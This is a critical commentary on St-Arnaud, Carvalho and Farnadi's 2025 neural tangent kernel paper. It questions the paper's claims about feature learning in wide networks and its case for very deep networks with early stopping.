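*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) challenges the common conclusions that infinitely wide networks learn no features and that very deep ones make trivial predictions.

They argue that many small changes can add up in a wide network. In a layer of N neurons, each activation changes by about 1/√N during training, so the length of the vector of changes stays of order 1 as N grows. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text from the text8 data set, and the last hidden layer moved by an average distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000.

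A change of order 1 in the layer's activations doesn't contradict the constant kernel, because the activation vector has a norm of order √N and the relative change becomes negligible as N grows. However, in the kernel regime the largest change in a single neuron should shrink with width, whereas the measured value rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of the hidden activations at two inputs changes during training, even at infinite width. Their proof equates the initial inner product with the covariance kernel, which is correct only after dividing by N. After that division, the change is at most of order 1/√N and vanishes in the limit. Their results therefore support only the narrower point that Jacot and colleagues had already made, that tiny changes in individual neurons add up. The experiment also does not test whether the altered features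 help with another task.

St-Arnaud and colleagues now give 1/4 as the limit of b/a for ReLU as depth grows, correcting the limit of 1 in *Understanding the Role of Depth in the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They accept that predictions become independent of the input if depth grows while the data set stays fixed. They propose increasing depth only as the data set grows and stopping training early.

Early stopping limits the effect of small eigenvalues. After training time t, with η = 1, the solution contains the factor (1 − e^(−λt))/λ in place of 1/λ. This factor is never larger than t, so a tiny eigenvalue cannot make the predictions arbitrarily large.

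The depth L should be at most of order 1/θ, where θ is the angle between the two closest training inputs. This matches the earlier finding that a ReLU kernel entry approaches its limit only when L is well above 3π/θ. For n inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)), so the permitted depth grows like n^(2/(d−1)). In three dimensions, it grows in proportion to n. In 128 dimensions, the example St-Arnaud and colleagues use, doubling the depth requires more than 10¹⁹ times as much data.

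The condition also concerns the closest pair of training inputs, whereas a prediction depends on how close the new input is to the training set. One close pair is therefore weak evidence about a typical new input. But the condition can also be too strict, since the ten-class example still gives useful predictions at depth 300 although no two of its images are close together.

The theorem bounds the size of predictions and shows that they vary with the input, but it doesn't bound their error. Most of the experiments measure the size of the prediction term or the smallest eigenvalue. In one test of accuracy, kernel regression at depth 30 with 500 MNIST images classified 87.4 percent of images correctly. The limiting matrix would give every new image the same prediction, so this accuracy must come from the differences that remain at depth 30. St-Arnaud and colleagues, however, take the result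 as a sign that the limiting solution describes very deep networks well.
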